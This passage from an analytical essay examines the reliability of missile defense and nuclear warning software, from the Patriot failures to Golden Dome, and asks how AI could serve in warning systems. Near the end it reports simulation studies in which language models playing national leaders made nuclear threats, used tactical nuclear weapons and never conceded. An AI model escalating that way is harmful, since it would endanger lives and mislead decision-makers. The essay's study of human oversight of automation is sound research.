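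The Patriot's designers had expected it to shoot at aircraft in Europe and to stay in one place for only a few hours. On 11 February, the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The system would lose its target at 50 percent, but nobody worked out how soon that would happen. The Army released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

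This fits Parnas's view that programmers make weapons software reliable by correcting it after use. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict. A defense against a single nuclear attack lasting half an hour would have allowed no time to install a correction. But the error was elementary, and an endurance test like one the Army ran later could have revealed it beforehand. The failure at Dhahran is therefore better evidence that organizations overlook avoidable errors than that errors of this kind are unavoidable.

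### Two allied aircraft in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a Pentagon advisory panel, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. In the same weeks, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members.

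The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the programmed criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just the ones Iraq might have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal, and much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed, but they had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

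Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that officers could take a second look before firing. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist, writes that radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track and that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a Navy F-18.

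Bomber crews could start their engines in June 1980 without committing anyone to further action, whereas in 2003 an order to prepare was in effect an order to fire. The officer who gave that order either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

The aircraft losses also show that even with a low error rate, mistakes can make up a large share of engagements when real attacks are rare. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots shot down two planes, or roughly one per 20,000 flights. But Patriots engaged only nine real missiles, so two of their eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft.

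The Defense Science Board blamed "largely automatic" operation and recommended giving operators more control. Hawley doubted this would be enough, because people are bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right and then intervening within a minute. He traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, the 1970s missile defense designed for a nuclear war, in which a mistaken shot would hardly have mattered. He had warned the Army about automation in 1992, so he had some stake in this explanation, but the British inquiry also criticized the crew's training.

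More human control could also weaken missile defense. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped letting Patriot crews fire without its permission. Hawley thought this effectively took the Patriots out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrived too quickly for anyone to get permission.

### Recent defenses against limited attacks

Later defenses have faced far more missiles. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, along with drones and cruise missiles, and only about nine of the ballistic missiles landed, according to FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025). Israel's defense ministry claimed to have intercepted 86 percent of Iran's ballistic missiles in June 2025 (Binnie, *Israeli MoD says 86% of Iranian ballistic missiles were intercepted*). JINSA (2026), an American think tank that supports close military ties with Israel, puts the rate for the 2026 war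 with Iran above 90 percent, but its figure includes drones.

These rates are hard to interpret. Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* considers an Iranian attack in which defenders used 30 interceptors to stop 15 missiles. Half the interceptors missed if defenders fired one at each target, but if they fired two at each, they stopped every missile they targeted. Some of the missiles may also have failed on their own. The figures from the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait are high too, but CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* notes that the United States had not independently verified them.

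Even allowing generously for exaggeration, this record contradicts the broadest version of the critics' claim. The software had to join sensors and weapons that different organizations had designed separately, which Parnas considered a major source of errors. In testimony to Congress, the director of the Missile Defense Agency credited the agency's command software with letting ships and ground batteries engage missiles that their own radars could not detect (Collins 2026). He also said the network was performing "exactly as intended", though an agency director has an interest in saying so. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* also reports that the defense largely succeeded, but with casualties and extensive damage to bases.

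The conditions were much easier than those SDI would have faced. The attacks came over weeks or years, and programmers could send out new software between them. Some misses were also tolerable because the warheads were not nuclear.

Iran also adapted, mixing drones with missiles to overload the defenses. Breaking Defense's *Iran's targeting of our THAAD TPY-2 radars is a big freaking deal* (2026) describes attacks on the radars. JINSA writes that Iran entered the war with a plan to dismantle the defense network and had some early success. Interceptors also ran low, and better software cannot replace a spent interceptor or a destroyed radar. By CSIS's count, the United States had fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors left and about 250 for THAAD, which intercepts at higher altitudes.

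### The American homeland system

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense, with about 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, is the main American defense against ICBMs. By the usual counts, it has hit its target in somewhat more than half of about 20 intercept tests since 1999. In a December 2010 test, the target flew properly, the interceptor launched and the sensors worked, but the interceptor missed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Early Christmas Present*.

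The system did better in later tests. It first hit an ICBM-class target in May 2017, in a test that included decoys, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. In March 2019 it succeeded in its first attempt to fire two interceptors at one target, according to Wasserbly's *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*. Janes reported that it hit an intermediate-range target in December 2023 in a test of a new booster setting.

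Suppose each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of hitting. If four are fired at one missile and succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.45⁴, or about 96 percent. At four per missile, 44 interceptors would be enough for 11 missiles. But the four would share much of their design and rely on the same radars and software to pick out the warhead. If the software misidentified a decoy as the warhead, all four could miss.

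The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, accepts that the system can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures if all the supporting sensors are working. But *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, DOT&E's assessment for fiscal year 2025, also finds that adversaries develop new threats faster than the agency can build realistic targets and models of them. The office rejected the agency's test plan in December 2024 because the plan did not provide enough resources for future flight tests. No one had adequately validated the computer models of the debris left by an interception, either. Such debris was also a problem for the plan to test SDI's battle groups one at a time.

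Nobody has tested this system against a large attack, and its designers never meant it to stop one. Its record is therefore evidence only about stopping a handful of simple missiles, which is far less than Reagan asked for.

### What programmers can now prove

Methods for writing reliable software have also improved more than Parnas expected. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia proved that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in the seL4 microkernel always behave as a formal specification requires. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. A computer checked every step of the proof, which greatly reduces the risk of mistakes in it.

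The original proof assumed that the hardware worked and that the compiler, some assembly code and the startup code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled machine code on some processors, and showed that the kernel can stop one program from reading or changing another's data without permission.

A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and an error in it can also make a correct program behave incorrectly. Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France addressed this problem with CompCert, a C compiler. They proved that if a C program's behavior is well defined, the compiled version behaves in a way the original allows, assuming their formal descriptions of C and the processor are accurate. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah used millions of random programs to test compilers and found errors in every one. CompCert's errors were in parts its proof did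 not cover, which is good practical evidence that the proofs were worth the effort.

Proofs of this kind are still far from covering a whole missile defense. The Fletcher study's estimate for SDI was ten million lines of code, about 1,150 times the length of seL4. Klein's project took about 20 person-years, so at the same rate a proof for SDI would take about 23,000 person-years, and probably more because so many parts would interact. Programmers can instead prove the most critical parts correct and use them to contain errors elsewhere. A kernel like seL4 might have kept the test scenario of November 1979 out of NORAD's live displays, if somebody had specified that separation, but it would not have protected against the faulty chip of June 1980.

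Proving the Patriot's software correct would have required stating how long the clock could run before its error became too large. That might have exposed the problem, but the Army would still have had to tell the crews about it.

Good management also mattered. In the early 1990s, GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* reported that the upgrade of the Cheyenne Mountain computers would arrive eight years late. CCPDS-R, a missile warning and display system within the same upgrade, became a textbook success because the contractor TRW tested the riskiest parts early and delivered the main software on schedule. Much of the praise comes from Walker Royce, who managed its software, and on-time delivery does not show how the system would perform in an attack.

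### Leveson's case for simplicity

In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) argues that nuclear command systems avoided catastrophe mainly because engineers kept them simple and avoided software in critical functions. Her clearest example is protection against accidental nuclear explosions. Engineers isolated the parts that could set off a bomb, made them respond only to signals unlikely to occur by accident, and designed them to stop working in abnormal conditions. They relied on simple mechanical devices whose behavior they could establish with great confidence.

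She thinks some complex software can be trusted. The space shuttle's flight software, for example, had very few errors in flight, which she attributes to detailed requirements, extensive testing, experienced staff and NASA's close control. She objects to methods that begin programming before anyone has specified the requirements. She would also bar artificial intelligence from nuclear command because nobody can provide adequate assurance for it.

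Leveson's method of hazard analysis covers dangerous interactions as well as broken parts. In 2005, analysts used it on the American missile defense system just before deployment, looking for ways an interceptor might launch by accident. Leveson illustrates the results with a fictional version of the system. In one scenario, an operator switches off every rule for removing old targets from the active list. If someone then enters the command to free weapons for firing, the computer instructs a launch station to prepare even with no missile in the sky. In another, commands to enable firing and later cancel it travel by different channels and arrive in the wrong order. The first case involves no component failure, so testing each component separately could easily miss it.

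Leveson's history of simple, conservative engineering fits bombs better than warning computers. NORAD's 427M computers ran millions of instructions, and programmers tested new software on the live system. The cautious part of the design was that no computer could launch a missile. It is also hard to credit engineering alone for preventing accidents, because Sagan's archival research shows that some incidents may have ended well by luck. Leveson's advice to keep designs simple does not depend on what prevented accidents in the past, because simpler designs are easier to check.

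### Golden Dome

The argument over SDI's software returned with Golden Dome, a missile defense system that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Its planners want to use satellites, radars, ground-based weapons and interceptors in orbit to protect the United States from ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. *Trade wars muzzle allied talks on Trump's Golden Dome missile shield* reports that General Michael Guetlein, who directs the program, has promised to defend the whole country by summer 2028 and to keep expanding the system through 2035.

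Guetlein has treated software as central from the start, as the Eastport group urged for SDI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors* reports that in January 2026 he made a basic command system his first priority and connecting interceptors to it his second. He calls the software a "glue layer" between sensors and weapons, according to GovConWire, and a group of companies is building it. DefenseScoop reported that the first large-scale tests in 2026 concentrated on command and software. Air University's *Golden Dome Will Protect Homeland, Provide Layered Defense, Leaders Say* quotes Guetlein as arguing that "the foundational technology exists today".

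Officials plan to develop Golden Dome in much the way Leveson warned against. *Inside Golden Dome's push to court commercial tech firms and investors* (Erwin, 2026) describes their effort to persuade companies that missile defense can resemble a modern technology platform. Collins promises tests at least every quarter and frequent software updates. This approach has an advantage, since rapid corrections helped in the Middle East and might have saved lives at Dhahran, but it is less useful for errors that only a large nuclear attack would reveal.

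Cost is a more prominent objection now than it was in Parnas's essays. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that Golden Dome would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, compared with the Pentagon's figure of $185 billion, according to *The Pentagon is quietly betting Golden Dome on a consortium*, an automatically updated web article. The two figures may cover different systems and periods, so they may not be directly comparable. Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026) quotes a senior official who calls integrating the space systems "the real challenge" and hopes that artificial intelligence and faster purchasing will cut costs.

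Critics have also revived the physical and political arguments. The physicist Frederick Lamb chaired the American Physical Society's 2025 study of missile defense, which cast doubt on whether the United States could reliably stop even a few relatively simple ICBMs. He returned to the subject in a seminar, *Golden Dome* (Lamb, 2026). Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?* reports that Senator Ed Markey warned that Golden Dome would "bury arms control". Critics discuss software mostly as a security problem. DefenseScoop's opinion article *Golden Dome cyber protection must be design choice, not afterthought* (2026) describes the planned network as tightly coupled and warns that it could collapse when the country needs it most.

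### Parnas's premises after forty years

Parnas based his case on six properties of the proposed system. These properties hold to different degrees for the defenses used against Iranian attacks and for a defense against a large nuclear attack.

| Premise | Defense against Iran's attacks | Defense against a large nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| Designers cannot know the targets and decoys in advance | Partly holds, since analysts could study earlier attacks | Holds |
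| Nobody can predict which sensors and links will survive | Partly holds, since Iran attacked radars | Holds |
| Nobody can test the system realistically | No longer holds, because combat has tested it | Holds for the system as a whole |
| The battle leaves no time for people or repairs | Holds within an engagement, but programmers can make repairs between attacks | Holds |
| Computers must meet deadlines under an unpredictable load | Weaker, because computers are far faster | Weaker, but damage could still remove computers |
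| The software joins many large, changing parts | Holds, but engineers have made it work | Holds |

Collins largely conceded the point about targets when he told Congress that defenders must assume every missile can maneuver throughout its flight, and that the spread of missiles may produce threats nobody anticipated.

Engineers have therefore handled large systems better than Parnas predicted, mostly by building them gradually and correcting them after use, but they have found no substitute for that experience. His conclusion still applies to a defense that must work the first time against an enemy who has prepared for it, and to Golden Dome to the extent that leaders expect it to do this. If they want only to stop a few missiles, or to make an attacker less sure of success, the evidence since 1991 is much more favorable.

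## What the arguments imply for AI in warning systems

Some people in the 1980s hoped that artificial intelligence (AI) would overcome the software problems Parnas described, and the Pentagon was already funding AI research. *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), proposed spending $600 million over five years on faster computers and on software that could see, understand language and reason. The program lasted ten years and cost a billion dollars, according to *Computer technology*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of a book on the program's history.

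### The Strategic Computing dispute

DARPA promised driverless vehicles for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a battle management system for the Navy. The Navy's system would forecast likely events from uncertain data, suggest actions, and explain its reasons. DARPA also mentioned defense against nuclear missiles as an extreme case, in which commanders would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems.

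Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman of CPSR assessed DARPA's plan in the *Communications of the ACM* in February 1985, and Computers and People (1985) reprinted the article that spring. They argued that DARPA's reasoning was circular. Faster weapons forced commanders to rely on computers, but computers could not cope with unpredictable events, so commanders still needed people. People could not keep up without computers, so DARPA proposed more powerful computers. They thought that neither computers nor people might be able to decide reliably under such conditions, and that the plan gave policymakers and the public "a false sense of security". They did not question the power of AI or object to military research as such.

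They also argued that AI lacked common sense. Someone who gives a friend directions to a house need not mention fallen trees or flat tires, because the friend will know what to do about them. Nobody knew how to give a computer that background knowledge, since people rarely notice they are using it. Their main example was the NORAD alerts, which people with judgment had stopped in time.

At a Senate hearing on missile defense in April 1984, before the article appeared, Senator Joseph Biden asked the panel to assume that the president made a mistake. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden said Cooper had convinced him that Cooper should not be running the program. Cooper also argued, more modestly, that computers would help assess a situation and predict the results of possible actions, leaving commanders free to think about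 strategy. Jacky, who wrote against the program, later called the Defense Department's responses to its critics "blustering".

CPSR may have taken the plan too literally. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper built the pitch around military products because the research program Robert Kahn envisioned at DARPA would have been hard to sell in Washington. A Pentagon task force had listed missile defense among seven promising uses of machine intelligence, and DARPA chose three of the other six. But Cooper's remark to Biden was about missile defense, and Congress had to judge the program by what its director said.

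Parnas devoted one of his eight essays to AI, and pointed out that people used the term in two ways. The first covered any program that solved a problem that had previously required human intelligence. Parnas had seen outstanding work of this kind, but it used ordinary scientific methods that did not carry over from one problem to the next. The second covered programs built from rules of thumb, including "expert systems", which imitated human specialists. Researchers asked specialists for their rules, coded them, and added another whenever the program failed on a new case. Parnas considered this dangerous because the rules were inconsistent and incomplete, and nobody could predict when the program would fail. It would also be hard to apply to missile defense, since there might be no human experts at telling warheads from decoys.

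John McCarthy, who disagreed with Parnas about nearly everything else in SDI, also thought it unwise to present AI as the program's savior.

Most AI today learns from examples instead of following rules stated by experts. This weakens Parnas's point about missing experts, because a program with enough correctly labeled examples of two kinds of object can learn to distinguish them even if no person can. His complaint about unpredictable behavior still applies, because a large neural network stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numbers, and engineers generally cannot use them to predict how it will treat an unfamiliar case. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that such models become harder to debug as they grow more complex, and that an attacker's exploits could spread through them unnoticed.

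### Current plans and rules

The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command and warning system, which by some estimates consists of 250 separate systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of $154 billion for this work from 2025 through 2034. The Space Force plans to move much of its missile warning to more satellites in lower orbits, which will probably produce far more data than people could examine unaided. Attack assessment still depends on dual phenomenology, and the primer's description of it does not mention AI.

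General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, the successor to SAC, said his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human "in the loop". TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials want AI to speed up decisions, route orders securely, process intelligence and manage maintenance. The officials promised that a machine alone would never decide to use nuclear weapons, but they also spoke of humans "in or at least on the loop". A person in the loop must act before the system proceeds, while a person on the loop watches and can intervene. The Patriot crews of 2003 were often closer to being on the loop.

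AI could do four quite different jobs in a warning system, and an error would have different effects in each.

| Job | Example | Likely effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Telling a rocket plume from sunlight on a cloud | One kind of sensor gives a false report or misses a launch, and the other kind may contradict it |
| Data fusion | Merging satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one assessment | Officers see a single false picture, perhaps without the contradictions that would have made them doubt it |
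| Decision advice | Predicting what an enemy intends and suggesting a response | Leaders choose badly even when the sensor data are right |
| Launch authority | Ordering missiles to fire | Nobody can reverse it |

The public rules are clearest about launch authority. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political commitment with no means of verification. It also did not define human control, so a president who personally ordered a launch because of a false AI assessment would have complied with it.

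Stated American policy goes further. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, and "informing" should cover warning. In section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it named were the functioning of weapons, the validation of orders, and human action in carrying them out. None of these would directly prevent a false warning from reaching a president who had only minutes to respond. Clifford Johnson described that situation in his second suit, where he argued that subordinates would in practice make the decision.

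### Learning without a specification

Borning began by arguing that it is hard to specify what a warning system should do in every circumstance. A learned system makes this harder in one way, because its designers do not write a complete specification. They collect examples, label them, and adjust the program until it labels most of them correctly. The examples serve as the specification, so the correct behavior is undefined for any situation they leave out. A proof like the one for the seL4 microkernel requires a precise statement of correct behavior, and nobody has one for recognizing a missile attack.

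Learning from data can also fill gaps that designers overlook. For example, a month of recordings from the Thule radar would have given a program many examples of echoes from the moon. The Soviet alarm of September 1983 would have been harder to prevent this way, because the satellites were too new to have produced many recordings.

Sensor data don't include all the information a warning system needs. A better classifier might have distinguished the Norwegian rocket of 1995 from a Trident missile by its path, but it could not have used a launch notice that apparently never reached the radar operators.

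### Testing without an attack

The evidence available for testing differs greatly among the four jobs. Satellites observe many real rockets, including those from more than 200 orbital launches a year, missile tests and recent wars. If a program detected all 3,000 launches in a set of recordings that it had not seen in training, its chance of missing a similar launch would be below about 1 in 1,000 by the 3/*n* rule. That would be useful evidence about sensor processing, provided that an enemy's missiles resembled the recorded ones.

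There are no recordings of a large nuclear attack, so *n* is zero for that case and the rule gives no bound. Engineers have to train and test fusion software on simulated attacks, with the limits Borning described. A learned system may recognize simulated attacks by some peculiarity of the simulator, in which case it would do very well in tests but might miss a real attack.

If engineers retrain a system every year, each version has run for at most a year. A year without a false alert rules out only rates above about three a year. The records of earlier versions are an uncertain guide to the current one, because retraining can change how a program treats cases it used to handle correctly.

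Strategic Command tests and measures parts of the nuclear command system. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2020 instruction that treats the system as testable and puts a number on the reliability of command and control procedures. Planners use such numbers to estimate the damage American weapons would do, so the numbers help predict whether crews would carry out an order. Carrying out an order is easier to rehearse than recognizing a false warning that nobody has imagined.

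### People who trust the computer

Officials have answered doubts about computers by pointing to the people who check them. Experiments suggest that people may not check a computer well when it is usually right.

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some students also had an automated aid that pointed out events and recommended responses. The researchers made the aid fail a few times, but the instruments stayed accurate and the students could always see them. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

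Even with these results, an aid can still reduce the number of events people miss. Suppose users respond to every event the aid reports and miss 41 percent of those it overlooks. If it overlooks 2 percent of all events, they will miss about 0.8 percent in total, compared with 3 percent without it. On these figures, an aid reduces the total missed if it overlooks fewer than about 7 percent of events. But a warning program is most likely to fail on unfamiliar events, which are the ones officials expect people to catch.

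Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a more military task in 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a national security scenario, sometimes with advice from a human analyst or AI. People who knew very little about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more tended to trust it too much, a tendency that leveled off among people with greater knowledge. Training might therefore help, but a small amount could lead people to trust AI more than they should.

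Neither experiment tested missile warning officers, who have much more training than students or members of the public and know what is at stake. But they also work under pressure that no experiment can reproduce. Moreover, the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had been trained to trust its system. Borenstein's worry about making command computers easier to use applies even more to a system that could explain its assessment in fluent English.

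Data fusion could weaken human checking even if officers stayed alert. Software that combined everything into one assessment, with a confidence of perhaps 97 percent, might hide contradictions like those that showed the June 1980 alerts were false. A single program would also be interpreting both the infrared and the radar data, so one error could affect both interpretations. Designers could avoid much of this by keeping the two streams separate and showing officers both, along with the combined result.

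### Whether leaders would gain time

Faster processing could give leaders more time to think. In Marsh's example of a submarine-launched missile, the president had at best about two and a half minutes to decide, so saving two minutes elsewhere would nearly double that. But software can save time only in processing data and informing people. A radar cannot detect a missile before it rises into view, and much of the delay in that example came from waiting for radar confirmation.

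Policy determines how the minutes saved by AI are used. Commanders could use them to question the crew at a radar station or wait for a second sensor, or they could promise the president a faster launch. The phrase "accelerate human decision-making" could describe either choice. If an enemy then developed weapons that arrived sooner, or came to fear a faster American launch and shortened its own procedures, both countries would have more automation but no extra time to decide. CPSR described this cycle in 1985.

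AI in warning systems is most dangerous under a policy of launch on warning. A country willing to ride out an attack has less need to decide quickly, so it can check an AI assessment as it would any other report.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to study AI advice to decision-makers by having language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) scored each model's moves on an escalation scale, with tactical nuclear use starting at 450 and a full strategic nuclear exchange at the maximum of 1,000. Every model made nuclear threats, but the models differed widely in how readily they used nuclear weapons. They often treated tactical use as a way to reach their goals, while strategic war was rare.

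No model made even a symbolic concession when it was losing. At most, models became less aggressive. *AI Arms and Influence* suggests that training may have made escalating easier to learn than conceding, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

Two of the full exchanges were partly accidental. The model GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game (950 on the escalation scale) and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other (725). A random element in the simulation then raised both moves to 1,000, a full exchange. In the first game, the model had stopped one step short of a full exchange and did not order one, which is close to what Bracken feared from forces on high alert. In the second, it was already using nuclear weapons, so chance had less to do with the outcome.

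Human players can escalate too, so researchers need to compare the models' behavior in these games with that of people. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and were very sensitive to changes in the scenario. Research is also moving beyond escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) includes scenarios about proliferation and arms control.

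These studies are a good reason not to take strategic advice from current language models without close scrutiny, but they are weak evidence about how AI would behave in a real warning system. The models received only a written description of the crisis, and different instructions might have produced different behavior. Companies also replace their models within months. Above all, a score for escalation does not measure whether a model would recognize a false warning. A program that processes infrared images does not reason about reputation or concessions, so it would need entirely different tests.

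### What AI could improve

The case for AI is strongest in sensor processing. A detector trained on images of sunlight on clouds from many seasons and orbits might reject more false plumes without missing more real ones. In the earlier illustration of a severe crisis, a tenfold cut in false alerts would raise the chance that an alert was real from about 83 to 98 percent. Officers would have fewer false alarms to resolve, but they would also get less practice at it, and the remaining false alarms would probably be more convincing.

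AI could also monitor the warning system itself. It might detect a sensor slowly drifting out of adjustment, or a circuit starting to produce odd patterns, before either caused an alert. Some of these checks don't require AI. A simple comparison of the messages NORAD meant to send with those SAC received would have caught the false numbers of June 1980.

AI could also cross-check sensors. If satellites report 200 missiles from one part of the ocean, a computer can predict when each radar should detect them and alert officers at once if nothing appears. Designers could let the program flag a warning as doubtful but never issue one, so it could not cause a false alert. It could still lead officers to doubt a real attack, a mistake that would matter most to a country that planned to launch on warning and much less to one prepared to wait.

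Cooper was right that people make mistakes and computers can catch some of them. In Hawaii in 2018, an officer mistook a drill for an attack, and a program with a record of drills in progress could have blocked the alert he sent. The record would have had to be reliable, because the same program could have blocked a genuine warning if the record wrongly showed a drill.

### How to measure a gain

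Engineers could show some benefits fairly quickly by running an AI system beside the existing one, with no connection to the forces, and comparing their reports. NORAD held 255 conferences on possible threats in 1983. If the AI system would have required only 128 in a similar year, while still detecting every real launch, chance could hardly explain the difference. Serious false alerts are too rare to compare this way. Ten years without one would rule out only rates above about 0.3 a year, and the old system might well have gone ten years without one too.

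Engineers could also keep recordings of past false alarms out of the training data and test whether the program identified them as false. The results would be stronger evidence if people outside the project chose the recordings and another team tried to deceive the program with decoys and false signals. Testers would also need to record how often a single input made the program misread data from both kinds of sensor, to find out whether the program undermined dual phenomenology.

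Researchers should test the people and the program together, since the official defense relies on the combination. They could give duty officers a long series of simulated warnings, some with correct advice from the program, some with wrong advice and some with none. If the officers rejected 300 false warnings in a row despite wrong advice, the 3/*n* rule would put their chance of accepting a similar one below about 1 percent. The officers would know that no lives were at stake, so the chance could be higher in a crisis.

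A government would also have to show how it used the time saved. If faster processing cut two minutes from an assessment and commanders shortened their conference by the same amount, nobody would have more time to find a mistake.
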